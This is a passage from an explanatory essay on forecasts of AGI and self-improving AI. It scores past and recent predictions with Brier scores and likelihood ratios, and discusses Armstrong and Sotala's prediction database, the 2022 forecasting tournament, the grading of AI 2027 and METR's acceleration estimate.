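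| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Yes |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its successor with no human involvement | End of 2028 | At least 60% | Not stated |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 | None given | Not stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One AI system passes a fixed set of tests | October 2032 | 50% | No |
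| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | None given | Not stated |
| LEAP panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2036 | 9–20% | Not stated |

Clark's 60% is consistent with the AI Futures Project's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, since his deadline is a year later. It is also consistent with Karpathy's ten-year estimate for AGI if AI can automate its own development well before it can match people at other work. Tadepalli's objection describes one way that could happen. A person could consistently believe that AI will probably build its successor by 2028 but that AGI probably won't arrive until the mid-2030s, though they would have to explain why automated researchers took so long to reach it.

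The AI Futures Project and the LEAP panel disagree, even allowing for their different definitions. The project gives a probability of at least 35% that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Such AI should easily meet the panel's definition of AGI, which sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of professionals, yet the panel gives AGI a probability of at most about 20% over ten years.

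A deliberate slowdown could explain the gap only if it were both likely and long. If a slowdown would rule out AGI until 2036, its probability would have to be at least 43% to bring the project's 35% down to the panel's 20%, and at least 69% to bring the project's 65% down to 20%. Both minimums are too low because they leave out the chance of AGI arriving between 2028 and 2036. The panel might also take years to agree that AGI exists, but probably not most of a decade if AI could already do all white-collar work. The panel's members answered before METR's report, so their next forecasts will show how much that evidence reduces the disagreement.

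## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Nobody has yet built AGI through self-improvement, so every ten-year forecast that has reached its deadline had the same outcome. That outcome only slightly favours the people who gave low odds, because forecasts of 1% and 10% both mean the event probably won't happen. Forecasts of smaller events, such as benchmark scores, provide more evidence about accuracy, and many recent ones were too low.

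### What a quiet decade proves

Suppose three people forecast the chance of self-improving AGI within ten years. Ana says 1%, Ben says 10% and Cara says 50%. Ten years pass and nothing happens. Ana had given this outcome a 99% chance, Ben 90% and Cara 50%. Dividing these figures shows how strongly the outcome favours Ana:

$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1, \qquad \frac{0.99}{0.50} \approx 2.$$

Someone who initially trusted Ana and Ben equally should now give Ana 52% of their trust and Ben 48%. If AGI had arrived, that single decade would have favoured Ben by a factor of ten. It would take 24 decades without AGI to favour Ana by as much, if each decade were a separate test of the same two forecasts.

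Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The table gives scores for three of the early forecasts, based on the ten-year probabilities implied by the dates the forecasters gave. Littman's score uses 2.7%, the highest probability consistent with his answers if the chance of the forecast event happening in a given year, if it has not happened already, never falls over time.

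| Forecast | Event | Ten-year probability | Brier score | Score if the event had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | Singularity, by way of seed AI | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Littman, 2011 | Human-level AI | 2.7% | 0.0007 | 0.95 |

Littman has the best score, but that doesn't show that he had the best estimate. If the evidence available in 2011 justified 20%, Littman would still have beaten Legg four times out of five, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Legg's better judgement would show over many such questions, where he would average 0.16 and Littman a worse 0.19, but the arrival of AGI is only one question.

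Confident forecasts are easier to test. Yudkowsky's curve put about 95% of its probability before the end of 2020, which gives a Brier score of 0.90. Someone who gave 10% by that date would have assigned 18 times as much probability as he did to what actually happened (90% against 5%).

### Ninety-five dated predictions

One forecaster's failure is weak evidence about the accuracy of others. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI by any route.

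Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged, because the database had about as many forecasts of one as of the other. He also had to judge whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

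The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. About a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, including 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. One cynical explanation is that forecasters choose dates close enough to make their work seem important but too distant to be checked during their careers. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread.

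Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the law did poorly.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect bad forecasts before they looked at the data. People become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI had received that feedback. It is also much easier to predict how long familiar work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody could predict when it would be solved.

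### The missing experts

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction. One of its eight labels, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who argued from a model was therefore counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups.

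Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the forecaster's field.

| Forecasters | AI expected in 10–25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thought that every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away, though he warned that the data were very sparse. But the groups now look quite different, so there is no longer support for the claim that a person's field doesn't matter.

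For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts cleaned up the data further by removing duplicates, summaries of surveys, predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few missing predictions, bringing the total to 65. The median date by Armstrong's method stayed at 2030. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' own method gave a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though these groups had only 13 and 16 members.

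Public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, as one would expect if people are more likely to publish exciting dates. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argues that optimists are also more likely to enter the field, which probably makes expert dates decades too early. The argument is plausible, but it relies on differences between groups of forecasters, which can't show which group is right until AGI arrives or many more predicted dates pass.

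### Did past forecasters really expect AI too soon?

Armstrong and Sotala inferred from the 15 failed predictions that newer ones probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that predictions with short timelines fail first, so a collection of failed predictions will overrepresent them.

Suppose 30 people made predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and each time ten said AI was 10 years away, ten said 20 and ten said 30. By the end of 2010, with no AI, 60 of the 90 predictions would have failed. Ten-year predictions would make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions, even though the mix of predictions was the same each time. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, the failed predictions resembled the whole group, so the mix probably did change over time.

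The oldest public predictions look too early. All six in the database from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, and 30 years was the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been like later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been one in 64.

In a 1970s survey, Donald Michie asked 63 researchers how long human-level AI would take. Their median answer was fifty years, which puts it in the 2020s. The survey offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the median is rough, but it suggests that ordinary researchers were much less hopeful than the famous quotations imply. The six people who made public statements may have been unusual among their colleagues.

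Forecasts that always put AI twenty years away, as in the old joke, are also weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they seem. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, a sensible forecaster would predict the same wait in 1980, 2000 and 2020. Repeating the prediction is a mistake only if the forecaster should have learned something in the meantime, and by 2020 forecasters had plenty of new evidence to learn from.

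Most predictions made since 2000 haven't reached their dates, so nobody can yet say they were too early. The evidence that people expect general AI too soon comes from a modest number of failed predictions, many of them made by enthusiasts.

### Nearer questions, and bigger surprises

Forecasts of specific abilities have resolved much faster. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and specialists, 38 now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, both groups underestimated AI on four prominent tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard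 at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result favours the specialists over the superforecasters by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. About 14 quiet decades would favour Ana over Ben by as much. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives a factor of about 65, but that is far too high because the results are not independent. Someone who underestimated how fast language models were improving in 2022 would have been wrong about all four.

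Specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and both expected too much progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So the AI results don't come from a general habit of underestimating new technology, which makes it more likely that forecasters had missed something about AI.

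Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

A more recent forecast, from spring 2026, already looks slow. The LEAP panel expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success on METR's benchmark by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings of task length, or one year at Kokotajlo's April 2026 estimate of four months per doubling. The panel could still be right if the trend slows sharply.

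Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months to arrive. He said his own forecast was also too slow, because the abilities he had projected in March 2025 for the end of 2026 arrived early.

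### Grading AI 2027

Most scenarios of the future are too vague to grade. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *AI 2027* by giving dates and numbers wherever they could. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), then checked the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by calculating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. For example, if a score was predicted to rise by 20 points in a year and rose by 13, progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace.

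Their overall result was about the same. Progress on the measured quantities ran at 58–66% of the scenario's pace, depending on how they combined the categories. Counting every prediction equally gave an average of 75%, which they considered a worse guide. Most of the predictions that didn't involve numbers were on schedule. In July 2026 they added that newer data put the pace nearer 75%.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after the publication date and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the same events run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Leaving out any help from automated research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

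One of the lowest grades was partly due to a measurement problem. The scenario estimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. METR then published its trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI, and the AI Futures Project decided that its estimate had been too high. Suppose a scenario predicts that the speed-up will rise from 1.2 to 1.4, but it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The increase is as large as predicted, but someone who still believes the starting figure was 1.2 will see no progress.

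The forecasters graded themselves, which is a reason for caution, although the grade wasn't flattering. The grade compares actual progress with the scenario's pace and doesn't test the probabilities they gave. Most of their median dates were later than the scenario's, so progress at 75% of its pace could fit those medians quite well.

### The 4% surprise

By November 2026 the same group had made an error in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo had given the recent acceleration a chance of about 4%. Lifland and colleagues say that in August, Kokotajlo's version of their model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. That figure came from a model with his inputs, so he might have bet at somewhat different odds. It also covered only the acceleration that AI caused, which is smaller than the 1.9-fold increase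 that METR measured.

Whether the event happened is uncertain too. METR's central figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, right at the threshold, but its wider range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3, so the AI-driven figure could be well below or well above 1.7. The forecast gets a very poor Brier score of at least 0.92 if the true figure is 1.75, but a score below 0.002 if it is 1.65. Outsiders can't settle this from METR's redacted report, which one sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said "is missing too much".

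One clear miss would not by itself discredit a forecast, since one in 25 events with a 4% chance should happen. But METR's own team and Greenblatt were surprised in the same direction, so their errors probably have a common cause, such as too much confidence that limited computing power would hold AI research back.

The surprise also shows how quickly a forecast's grade can go out of date. In February, AI's help with research was one of the areas where the scenario looked too fast, but by November it looked too slow in that area, based on METR's central estimate.

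### Does accuracy on small steps carry over to AGI?

The two records seem to conflict, since people have often expected general AI too early but have lately expected specific abilities too late. They differ partly because different people made the forecasts. Many of the failed AGI dates came from people who volunteered a prediction, while the tournament recruited its forecasters and asked them all the same questions. The 63 researchers Michie surveyed were also asked for their forecasts, and they gave a much later date than the enthusiasts of their time.

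Another part of the explanation is that forecasting questions with clear answers resolve first, and AI has improved fastest on tasks where answers are easy to check. Naam found that the length of OpenAI's internal research tasks that its AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. If he is right, forecasters underestimated progress on test scores and overestimated progress in research in the same year.

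Sarma and colleagues report that AI often reaches the top of a leading benchmark within two years of the benchmark's release, and that test questions have leaked into training data. Some forecasters may have judged AI's abilities correctly but overestimated how much ability a high score requires. This explanation is weaker for the Olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks, so the tournament gives no support for choosing long-range forecasters by their short-range scores. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts for 2025 supports the same conclusion. The tournament's own AGI question, whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by 2030, is still open. Specialists gave it 9% and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the specialists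 strongly, since they gave it nine times the probability that superforecasters did, but a no would favour the superforecasters only slightly, since their probability for that outcome was less than a tenth higher.

Still, a surprise about a small step can be evidence about AGI even if it doesn't identify the best forecaster. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that AI is on a fast path, where AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and an 80% chance that it is on a slow path, where AGI has only a 5% chance. Their overall ten-year probability is 14%. Then an AI achieves something much sooner than they expected. The table shows how they should respond if this had a 40% chance on the fast path. (All these numbers are invented.)

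| Chance of the surprise on the slow path | New chance of being on the fast path | New ten-year probability of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 28% |
| 30% | 25% | 16% |
| 40% | 20% | 14% |

A surprising advance in AI is evidence that AGI is near only if the advance would have been less likely with AGI still far off. By that standard, high scores on academic questions are fairly weak evidence. AGI didn't quickly follow machines' victories at chess or *Jeopardy!* Someone who expects AGI to come late can accept that AI will master one exam after another and still doubt that it will learn to do the rest of people's work.

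Many people expect AGI to take decades because they doubt that AI will speed up research much before it can do nearly everything. METR's finding of an unexpected acceleration in AI research is direct evidence against that view, if it holds up. It should change a forecast of self-improving AGI more than the Olympiad medal does, even though the medal is much easier to verify.
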